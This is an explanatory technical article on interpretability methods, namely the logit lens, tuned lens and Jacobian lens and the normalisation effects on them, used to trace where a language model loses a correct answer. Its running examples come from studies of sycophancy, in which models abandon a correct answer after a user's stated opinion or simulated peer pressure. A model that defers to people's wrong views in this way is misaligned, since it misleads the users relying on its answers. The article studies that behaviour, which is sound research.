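# Locating where a language model overwrites a correct answer: the logit lens and activation patching

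## What does it mean for a language model to overwrite a correct answer?

A language model computes each answer in a series of steps called layers. When the final answer is wrong, the correct one sometimes appears at an intermediate layer. Interpretability researchers combine two methods to find where the correct answer was lost. The logit lens turns the internal state after each layer into a provisional prediction, showing which answer leads at that point. Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measures how much the output changes. Both methods require access to a model's weights, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and much of it is in preprints.

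*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Given a four-option science question on its own, a model correctly picks (D), helium. When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", it picks (B), hydrogen. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model still preferred the correct text both when they swapped the letters and when they swapped the texts, so a habit of choosing one particular letter does not explain the first answer.

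The two runs show that the model can reach the answer helium from this question, but not that it also did so in the second run. Calling the error an overwrite assumes that it did, which is the point in dispute.

### From prompt to answer

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector of numbers, 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and the layers then revise it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

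A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by its own matrix, and adds the result to the vector at the given position. Heads are therefore the parts that move information from one token to another. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

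Both parts add to what is already there. If $x^{l}$ is the vector at some position after layer $l$, and $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention block and MLP, then

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. No layer can literally overwrite anything in it. An early layer's contribution stays in the sum, and a later layer can only add something that cancels or outweighs it.

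The prediction depends on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, the answer position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt, and its scores determine the next token. Chen and colleagues end their prompts with the start of a reply that stops after an opening bracket, so the next token has to be a letter.

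Three operations turn the final vector at that position into a prediction. The final normalisation, in the form that Llama models use, divides the vector by a measure of its size, $s$. The unembedding takes the dot product of the result with a direction $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and that number is the token's logit. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. For a correct answer $c$ and a particular wrong answer $w$, the quantity of most interest is the logit difference,

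$$\text{logit}(c) - \text{logit}(w) = \frac{(u_c - u_w)\cdot x^{L}}{s},$$

where $x^{L}$ is the residual stream after the last layer and the directions $u$ absorb the normalisation's learned weights. The correct answer is ahead of $w$ when the difference is positive. Because $x^{L}$ is a sum, the difference is a sum too. With the scaling held fixed, every head and every MLP contributes a term of its own, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in full. Dividing by $s$ can shrink a lead but cannot reverse it. A reversal requires later components whose terms favour the wrong answer.

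The formula also shows that only a small part of the residual stream directly affects the choice. Four options have only three independent differences of this kind, so only three directions out of about 4,096 have a direct effect. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), a study of how speech language models classify emotion, points out that the final state may contain information outside those three directions, but that this information cannot directly change the options' relative scores.

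### The linear probe

To look for an answer outside those directions, researchers use a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher runs the model on many prompts with known answers and stores the residual stream $h$ at one layer and position. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts a property such as the number of cats in a paragraph. For a choice among several classes, there is one such score per class. Finally, the researcher tests whether the fitted probe also works on prompts outside the training set.

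Like the unembedding, the probe takes a dot product with the residual stream. But the unembedding's directions were learned in pretraining and the model's output depends on them, whereas the researcher chooses the probe's direction afterwards to fit the labels. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) argue that high probe accuracy shows that the correct answer can be decoded from a layer, while high accuracy through the model's own unembedding shows that the answer lies along a direction the model later decodes from. They consider the second result more meaningful.

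A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) lists this reliance on correlation among the standard criticisms of probing, along with doubts about the choice of classifier and baselines.

The baselines substantially affect how common overwriting appears to be. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports the share of wrong answers for which the correct one remained readable inside the model. With a trained probe, the share was between 27.2% and 30.8%, depending on the model, but a probe of the same design trained on randomised labels still flagged between 10.0% and 14.9%. The logit lens gave 23.2% to 41.8%, and the errors it identified only partly matched those identified by a separately tuned reader. By each of these measures, most of the wrong answers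 had no readable correct answer that later layers could have overwritten.

### Four accounts of the error

Suppose again that a model answers helium without the cue and hydrogen with it. At least four things may have happened inside the model, and they should leave different traces.

The word "overwrite" best describes late override, in which the correct answer takes the lead at the answer position in a middle layer and a later layer puts a wrong answer ahead of it. The logit difference should then be positive at some middle layer and negative at the end, with the change of sign concentrated in a few layers. Removing what those layers added should bring back the correct answer. Halawi and colleagues use the name "overthinking" for a similar effect, in which the final layers reduce the model's accuracy when the examples in a prompt have wrong labels.

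The correct answer may also never take the lead. Under prevention, something in the prompt diverts the computation before the answer forms. The logit difference becomes positive in the run without the cue and stays near zero or goes negative in the run with it. Removing late layers would then not recover the correct answer, and the cause must lie earlier, in whatever brought the cue to the answer position. Chen and colleagues find this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the user's opinion affects the state at the answer position from about layer 12, while the choice of an answer emerges only from layer 17.

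The literature does not always distinguish these two accounts. The abstract of *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "structural override of learned knowledge". But the paper's layer-by-layer readings of the same Llama model point to prevention, and its body states that when the prompt includes a user's opinion, the model never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer.

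In a readout failure, the correct answer is present at the answer position, but not along the directions that the unembedding reads. A probe can therefore find it where the logit lens, which uses the unembedding, mostly cannot. The clearest example so far comes from a single-author preprint on counting, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, in which Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how many items of some kind a passage mentions. Probes on the model's internal states accounted for over 99% of the variance in the true count, yet the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time, even with its choice restricted to the digits 1 to 9. If the readout is at fault, a different readout of the same state should do better. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests this by holding the final state fixed and decoding it with the unembedding from another stage of the model's training.

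Finally, the correct answer may be present at another token position but never reach the position where the model predicts the next token. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies sentences such as "iPhone was developed by", which GPT-2 small completes with "Apple". In the early layers, the logit of the correct answer is highest at the position of the subject, "iPhone", and attention heads have to move the information from there to the end of the sentence. If they fail, a lens reading or a probe should find the answer at the subject's position but not at the end, and the heads that normally move it should be attending to some other token.

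This last account can overlap with prevention. In Chen and colleagues' proposed mechanism, the opinion causes heads to fetch information from the wrong option's token instead of the correct one's. This prevents the correct answer from forming at the answer position but leaves it where it was. The overlap with readout failure is easier to resolve because it depends on which positions were probed. Many of Garcia's probes used an average over the positions of the counted words, which doesn't show whether the count reached the answer position. Further probes found the count at the last token too, from layer 2 onwards, so for that model the failure was not due to the count never reaching that position.

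### Erased or outcompeted

Late override can happen in two ways. Suppose that at a middle layer the correct answer has a logit of 6 and the wrong one a logit of 4. In erasure, later layers cancel the correct answer's component in the residual stream, which might lower its logit to 1 while the wrong answer's stays at 4. If the correct answer is instead outcompeted, later layers might raise its logit to 9 but raise the wrong answer's to 12. In both cases the logit difference goes from +2 to −3, and the correct answer's share of the two answers' combined probability falls from 88% to 5%.

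So neither the logit difference nor the probability shows whether a rival outcompeted the correct answer or the model erased it. Distinguishing the two requires tracking each logit separately, relative to a reference such as the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Intervening on the model is a more direct test. If a rival outcompeted the correct answer, blocking the components that promote the rival should bring the correct answer back. If the correct answer was erased, there may be no such components to block, and restoring it requires undoing the cancellation.

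Elhage and colleagues describe how a layer could erase information, which otherwise persists in the residual stream, by writing its negative. In the weights of small models, they saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this, including neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They suggest that these neurons and heads may serve to free up space for other information. If so, a correct answer could disappear for reasons that have little to do with the cue.

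The iPhone experiment better illustrates a rival answer being written more strongly than the correct one. Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". At the answer position, the average logits of the true and false completions both rise from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and the false one finishes ahead in 96% of cases. This is a weak example of an override, though, because there is no sign that the true completion led earlier. The first five layers add almost nothing to the margin in either direction, and the false completion pulls ahead after that. The word "Redefine" also arguably makes "Google" the right continuation.

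Claims of suppression need checking against this distinction. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, concludes that most of the suppression of the correct count happens in the last two layers. It measures the gap in probability between incorrect and correct answers, which grows whether the correct answer becomes less likely or an incorrect one becomes more likely. The result shows that the correct count loses out in the late layers, but not that anything there cancels it.

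Probes have the same limitation. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained a probe on ordinary multiple-choice prompts and applied it unchanged to prompts in which a panel of simulated peers pressed for a wrong answer. In the most effective condition, the model gave in on 99.75% of questions and the probe picked the correct option on 0.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy that far below chance means that the internal state now resembles the state for a wrong option. This could happen if the correct answer's component were cancelled, or if it remained and a larger component for a wrong answer were added. The paper therefore calls the flip in the probe's reading "substitution" and reserves "suppression" for the mechanism.

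## How does the logit lens read a prediction from a middle layer?

A language model normally applies its unembedding only to the final residual stream. But the vector after each earlier layer has the same length, so the unembedding can compute token scores from it too. In the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on a GPT-2 model with 48 layers and about 1.6 billion parameters, and called the method the logit lens.

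The readings often made sense well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", the early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, where the text has "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. According to the post, the lens reveals only part of the information in the residual stream. For example, in a prompt that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the correct continuation "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers, although the model must have kept some record of the word to copy it.

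A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had done much the same with BERT, a model that fills in masked words, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. They fed each hidden layer to BERT's output layer, which had received only the last one in training, and the output layer reconstructed the input sentence. GPT-2's middle layers, by contrast, almost never decode to the input token. They mostly decode to guesses about the next token, so the lens can follow an answer as it forms.

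### Scoring a middle state as if it were the last

The final vector is the state after layer $l$ plus everything that later layers add:

$$x^{L} = x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a^{k} + m^{k}).$$

As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens sets the sum on the right to zero. What is left goes through the model's usual last steps:

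$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x^{l})\big).$$

Here norm is the final normalisation, and each row of $W_U$ is the unembedding direction for one token. The result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing, which is why *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the underlying scores "pseudo-logits".

Applying the unembedding to a middle state does not always give a sensible result. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that rotates the vector at every layer and still computes the same outputs as GPT-2, but whose middle states would produce noise when unembedded. The post offers two reasons why real models mostly avoid this. Each layer adds to its input, so directions keep their meaning from layer to layer unless changing them improves training performance. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes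 over a few big ones. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it predicts that traces of the input token should fade gradually, whereas in GPT-2 they mostly vanish after the first layer.

The logit lens is also affected by where the model applies normalisation. In most current models, each attention block and MLP normalises its own copy of the residual stream, not the stream itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, describes models that instead normalise the stream after every addition. The final vector is then no longer a plain sum, and a lens that applies only the final normalisation skips the ones in between. Even in models of the usual design, the format of the residual stream can change between layers. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through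 Lenses*, 2026) uses an estimate of how small changes at a layer carry through to the end.

### Drawing the curve

To follow an answer through the layers, a researcher writes a prompt whose next token has to be the answer, then picks one token for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer. The right token to pick can depend on the model, because in some models the token for an answer letter includes the space before it (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024, *Answer, Assemble, Ace*). For answers longer than one token, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that forbid the model to use a certain word, scores only the first token. This would not separate two answers that begin with the same token.

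The researcher then runs the model once, stores the vector at the answer position after each layer, and applies the formula to each stored vector. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 32 readings. The last reading should match the model's output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* checks this for every prompt. The check catches errors such as normalising a vector twice. Repeating the procedure on the matched prompt, with the user's opinion added or removed, gives a second set of readings to compare with the first.

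Researchers usually average such curves over many prompts, which can be misleading. Suppose the logit difference at some layer is +1 in 60% of prompts and −3 in the other 40%. The average is −0.6, even though the correct answer leads in most prompts. To show a late override, the researcher has to count the prompts in which the correct answer leads at a middle layer but not at the final layer.

### Which quantity to plot

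The formula gives tens of thousands of probabilities per layer, so the researcher has to summarise them to plot them. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual format as a grid of layers and token positions, with the top token in each cell and a colour for its probability, its rank or the entropy (how spread out the whole prediction is). The top token alone does not show how close the correct answer came. The correct answer's rank shows its place in the order but not the margin, since a token in second place could have a probability of 49% or 0.1%. *interpreting GPT* plots the rank of the token that the model finally chooses, so when that token is wrong, the plot does not show how the correct answer ranked.

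Probability measures a token against the whole vocabulary, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that it makes models with different logit scales comparable. But a plot of probabilities can hide changes in unlikely tokens. Raising a token's logit by one takes its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.27%. With 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the average probability is 0.002%, so a token could become a hundred times more likely than that and still appear close to zero on the plot. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, all the curves stay near zero up to layer 21 of a 28-layer model and separate in layers 22 to 27. The paper suggests that the instruction takes effect in those layers, but the effect may have started earlier, when the probabilities were too small for the plot to show a difference.

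The logit difference does not have this problem. The total in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels in a comparison of two:

$$\log P(c) - \log P(w) = \text{logit}(c) - \text{logit}(w).$$

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) uses this identity to compare open models with closed ones that reveal only a few probabilities. The identity also means that the lens can show a preference between two answers even when both are unlikely. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) plots this quantity with a tuned lens to find the layers at which a model leans towards the user's suggested answer.

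The logit difference leaves out all other tokens. A difference of +2 could mean that the correct answer has a probability of 0.0074% and the wrong one 0.001%, while some unrelated word leads. The model could then hardly be said to have the correct answer at that layer. To catch such cases, Wiegreffe and colleagues also plot the highest score among all tokens that are not answer options. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, two of their models, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, sometimes first gave high scores to A, B, C and D and switched to the letters in the prompt only at a late layer. A plot of only the four listed options would not show the early scores for A, B, C and D.

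When there are several wrong answers, the researcher also has to decide which logit to subtract. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the letter-counting study, subtracts the average logit of the two most likely wrong counts. This can make the score positive even when a wrong count has the highest logit. For example, if the correct count has a logit of 5 and the wrong ones have 6 and 0, the score is 5 − 3 = 2, but the model answers incorrectly. Subtracting the highest logit among the wrong answers avoids this problem.

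The same study measures suppression by the gap in probability between the wrong and correct answers, which depends heavily on their combined probability. Suppose the wrong answer has 0.02% and the correct one 0.01% at a middle layer, and they end at 60% and 30%. The gap grows from 0.01 to 30 percentage points, but the logit difference is unchanged because the wrong answer is still twice as likely as the correct one. A gap that opens in the last two layers may therefore show only that probability was shifting toward numbers in general. Plotting the logit difference at the same layers would show whether the correct count also became less likely relative to the wrong one.

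Other studies use only the logits of the answer options. Wang and colleagues calculate a decision score for each of the four options by subtracting the lowest logit from the option's logit and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The option with the highest logit always scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0, so logits of 2.01, 2, 2 and 2 give the same scores as 9, 2, 2 and 2. An option's score can also change when only the lowest logit changes. If the correct answer has a logit of 3 and the highest and lowest are 5 and 1, it scores 0.5. If the lowest then drops to −3, the correct answer scores 0.75, although its logit is still 2 below the highest.

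*Overthinking the Truth* reports calibrated accuracy at each layer. For tasks with two labels, a prediction counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. This corrects for a model's general preference for one label. But if the correct label has a probability of 30% and a median of 20%, the prediction counts as correct even though the other label has 70%. High accuracy at a middle layer is therefore good evidence that the layer carries information about the answer, but weaker evidence that the correct answer had the highest probability there.

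Some curves summarise the whole distribution. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) plots entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between neighbouring layers, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Neither shows which tokens are responsible for a change. Wang and colleagues use KL divergence to compare runs with and without the user's opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the divergence rises only after the decision score has turned, at about layer 19. They infer a two-step process in which the preference shifts first and the internal representation changes later. But when other tokens hold nearly all the probability, a shift among the four answer letters barely affects the KL divergence, so the delay may come from the choice of measure and not from a second step in the model.

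### What the normalisation does to the reading

Every reading also depends on the final normalisation. In Llama models this is RMS normalisation, and the scale $s$ is the vector's root mean square,

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. After the division, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The lens calculates $s$ afresh at every layer, so a token's score can change because the vector as a whole has grown or shrunk.

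A model with two coordinates and two tokens is enough to show the effect. The right token's row in the unembedding is (1, 0), the wrong token's is (0, 1), and the gains are 1, so each token's score is one coordinate divided by $s$. The middle state is (3, 1). A late layer adds (0, 4) in one version of the model and (−3, 1) in the other.

| State | $s$ | Right token's score | Wrong token's score | Logit difference | Right token's probability |
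|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, (3, 1) | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.45 | +0.89 | 71% |
| After adding (0, 4): (3, 5) | 4.12 | 0.73 | 1.21 | −0.49 | 38% |
| After adding (−3, 1): (0, 2) | 1.41 | 0.00 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 20% |

When the layer adds (0, 4), the right token's coordinate stays at 3, but its score falls from 1.34 to 0.73 because the vector is now almost twice as large. On a plot, this drop would look like suppression. When the layer adds (−3, 1), it does cancel the right token's coordinate. In both versions, the wrong token leads by 2 before normalisation, and those unnormalised scores would give the right token a probability of 12%.

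To tell an erased answer from an outcompeted one, researchers need to plot the two logits separately and keep the scale fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that researchers often treat the scale as a constant. In the example, dividing both the middle and the final state by the final $s$ distinguishes the two cases correctly. The right token's score stays at 0.73 when the layer adds (0, 4) and falls from 2.12 to 0 when it adds (−3, 1).

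Rescaling can change the probabilities even when a layer writes nothing about either token. Suppose the vector has a third coordinate, and both tokens' rows have a zero there. The correct token has a probability of 75% at (3, 1, 0) and 62% at (3, 1, 6). As the third coordinate grows, the correct token's probability falls toward 50% and the other token's rises toward it, but neither crosses 50%, because dividing by a positive $s$ cannot change the sign of the logit difference.

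Some neurons in real models work through this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies last-layer neurons whose output is large but lies almost entirely in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The researchers set each neuron to its average activation, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it fixed. With the scale fixed, much of the effect on the model's loss disappeared, and for some neurons nearly all of it. These neurons, which also appear in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2, make the model less confident but rarely change which token ranks first. A correct answer's probability can therefore drop in the last layer without any component acting against that answer in particular. But rescaling accounted for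 only a small part of the change in the logit difference when Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from prompts with yes-or-no questions.

The rule about the sign holds exactly for RMS normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned constant vector after the division. That vector contributes a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the scale, so rescaling alone can reverse the order of two answers when their logits are close. For example, if the residual stream contributes 2 divided by the scale and the constant contributes −0.5, the difference is +0.5 at a scale of 2 and −0.1 at a scale of 5.

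Published versions of the lens also differ in how they treat the learned gains. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the complete final normalisation because the unembedding was trained on its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the formula with no normalisation, and nostalgebraist's original plots include the division but not the gains. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* describes using the normalisation layer that corresponds to each state, which would apply a different set of gains at every layer. The gains multiply each coordinate by its own factor, so leaving them out or taking them from another layer can change which answer leads. Two studies could therefore disagree about whether the correct answer was ever ahead, even with the same model and prompts.

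## When does the logit lens show a correct answer that is not there, or miss one that is?

The logit lens gives a sensible reading of a middle layer if that layer already stores a candidate answer along the direction that the unembedding reads, but the architecture doesn't ensure this. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out, each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding.

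Both kinds of error can occur in a model with three coordinates. Suppose the unembedding reads the score of "Paris" from the first coordinate and the score of "Rome" from the second. A middle layer might store Paris in the third coordinate, and a later layer might copy it into the first. The lens gives both cities the same score at (0, 0, 5), so it misses the answer. The middle layers might instead use the first coordinate to mark that the prompt is about Europe, and a later layer might clear it. The lens then puts Paris ahead at (5, 0, 0) on every prompt about Europe. If the model answers "Rome" to a question about France, the curve looks like a late override, even though no layer computed the correct answer.

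This can happen even though the residual stream is a sum. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that additive updates are a weaker property than the linearity people often cite in support of the logit lens. In the example, Paris can reach the output from the third coordinate only because a later layer reads that coordinate and adds to the first one.

### Bias and drift in the 2023 experiments

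Belrose and colleagues measured these problems in 2023 on open models with up to 20 billion parameters. These models are old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones, but they show how badly the lens can fail. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that keeps the model's own last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Looking for an overwritten answer in the middle layers of these models would have found nothing, whether or not the answer was there.

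Even where the readings looked sensible, the lens favoured some tokens regardless of the input. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large body of text and compared the result with the average of the final predictions. If the lens were unbiased, each token's average probability would match its average at the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that a biased lens's predictions across layers should not be read as a belief that changes with new evidence, since anyone who knew the bias could predict the change in advance.

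Directions can also drift without favouring any particular token. For each layer, the researchers computed the covariance matrix of the residual stream, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and then compared the matrices across layers. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. When the researchers excluded those two, the similarity between layers declined smoothly as the layers got further apart.

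The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, so a sudden turn at the end of a lens curve may come from a change of format rather than from anything the last layer did to the answer. If the drift were smooth, the lens would be most reliable in the late layers, where a late override should show up.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, transforms the middle state before unembedding it:

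$$p^{l}_{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l x^{l} + b_l)\big).$$

The matrix $A_l$ maps layer $l$'s directions to those of the last layer. The vector $b_l$ represents the average output of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ separately for each layer to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction on ordinary text.

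The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better on all the models tested. To check whether the tuned lens relied on the same directions as the model, the researchers erased individual directions from the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The more an erasure changed the tuned lens's prediction, the more it tended to change the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

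The training target is a problem for tracing an overwritten answer, though, because the tuned lens learns to use any clue in the middle state that helps predict the final output, even if the model has not yet computed the answer. Suppose a middle state carries only the topic of the prompt, and in the training text this topic leads the model to predict "Paris" 90% of the time. The best possible tuned lens would then give Paris a probability of 90%. On a prompt where Paris is correct but the model outputs "Rome", the curve would show the correct answer losing its lead, although the middle state held only the topic. The tuned lens can also hide a real override if clues in the middle state point to the wrong answer the model is going to give, because the lens then shows that answer early.

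Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's output, not correct labels, so that training would not reward it for learning more than the model had learned. But the lens can still learn to predict that output from an early layer, before the model has computed it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report signs of such guessing in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe a prompt that the model answers in steps, from the concept of colour to the planet Mars to the answer "red". The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments below about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards and never ranked Mars first. The researchers say the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

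The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets early readings differently, and says the tuned lens reveals that factual information often emerges much earlier in the network than the logit lens would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues' measurements are evidence against this for the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In those layers, $A_l$ was effectively the identity, and without $b_l$ the tuned lens gave almost the same predictions as the logit lens. Since $b_l$ is the same for every prompt, it cannot carry information about any particular answer. But "red" first appeared slightly above those layers, so these measurements do not show whether that reading was a guess.

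### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens that does not learn to predict the output at all. It starts from the question of how a small change in the middle state would affect the final one. What the later layers add to $x^l$ depends on $x^l$ itself, so the derivative of the final state with respect to the middle one is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the later layers' outputs. This derivative, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the change in each final coordinate per small change in each middle coordinate. It varies from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over a corpus:

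$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right], \qquad p^{l}_{\text{J}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l x^{l})\big).$$

The average covers 1,000 text samples, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The logit lens is the special case where $J_l$ is the identity, so it leaves out how later layers respond to the middle state.

Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens picks up words that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not just as the next token. The researchers tested it on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. On the multi-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for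 a concept changed the output about twice as much as erasing either of the other lenses' directions.

The order changed when the task was to match the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to see intermediate steps, not early guesses. But it limits what the Jacobian lens can show about an override. If the correct answer ranks high at a middle layer, the model has that concept in a form it could put into words. The concept may be the leading candidate for the answer or just something the prompt brought up, so ranking above the wrong answer doesn't show that the model was provisionally predicting it.

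The Jacobian lens can also favour tokens regardless of the prompt, since its formula has no term like $b_l$ to correct a constant offset. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used it to decode the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, and found that it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The same study describes a refined version, the J++-lens, which averages the Jacobian separately over clusters of similar states. It then weights the clusters so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps on a set of labelled tasks, and this use of labels makes it somewhat more like a probe.

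Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large Claude models and left open whether smaller models behave the same way. In 2026, an independent experimenter reported that the Jacobian lens failed to replicate on GPT-2 small and medium (124 and 355 million parameters). The experimenter used 60 prompts to compare how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model finally put first. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer the two were nearly tied, with median ranks of 220 and 221.

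This result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Gurnee and colleagues had themselves found the Jacobian lens to be worst at matching the next token. The logit lens also did better in a second test, which scored tokens up to five positions ahead. That is harder to explain, because the Jacobian lens should in principle capture those tokens. The experiment did not test whether the Jacobian lens recovers unspoken intermediate concepts, or whether its directions have larger effects on the output. It also used a model family on which the logit lens works unusually well, and a Jacobian lens fitted on at most 150 text samples, although Gurnee and colleagues saw an advantage with as few as 10. The logit lens remains the better choice for plotting which answer leads in GPT-2, but it is unclear whether that holds for open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

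A fitted lens also has to match the model, although Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat version of it, as one trained on Vicuna itself. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, took the more cautious approach of fitting a new Jacobian lens on its instruction-tuned Gemma model, because the published lens came from the base version. It kept the published lens as a secondary reading.

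### Two false signs of an override

If the logit lens favors the same answer on every prompt, its reading doesn't indicate which answer is correct, but it can still make errors look like late overrides. Suppose a test has 100 questions whose correct answer is "yes" and 100 whose correct answer is "no", and the lens puts "yes" ahead at layer 15 on all of them. The model's final answers lean toward "no", with 40 errors on the yes-questions and 10 on the no-questions. In the 40 errors on yes-questions, the correct answer leads at layer 15 and loses later, so 80% of the 50 errors look like late overrides. Scoring only the yes-questions would raise this to 100%.

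Reporting the rate separately for each correct answer exposes the problem. Here it is 100% for "yes" and 0% for "no", which averages to the 50% that a constant reading always gives with two options. Balancing the questions is not enough, because the errors may still be unbalanced, as they are in this example. Another control removes any constant lean by subtracting from every reading the average logit difference between "yes" and "no" at that layer, taken over equal numbers of both kinds of question. Belrose and colleagues used a similar correction, calibrated accuracy, when they extended Halawi and colleagues' work to BLOOM and GPT-Neo. After either correction, a good score no longer means that the correct answer ranks first.

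When every question has its own answer, there is no single pair of tokens to average over, so *Silent Dissent* uses a control entity. To test whether an agent that has given in still represents an intermediate step of its original reasoning, the researchers count how often a token for that step ranks among the lens's top 100. They then subtract the same count for the control entity, so that a general bias toward names in the lens does not raise the score.

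The study also fixed its band of layers in advance. A researcher who instead counts a prompt as an override whenever the correct answer leads at any middle layer will find overrides on almost every prompt. If the readings at five layers were random and independent, with two possible answers, the correct answer would lead at least once on 97% of prompts.

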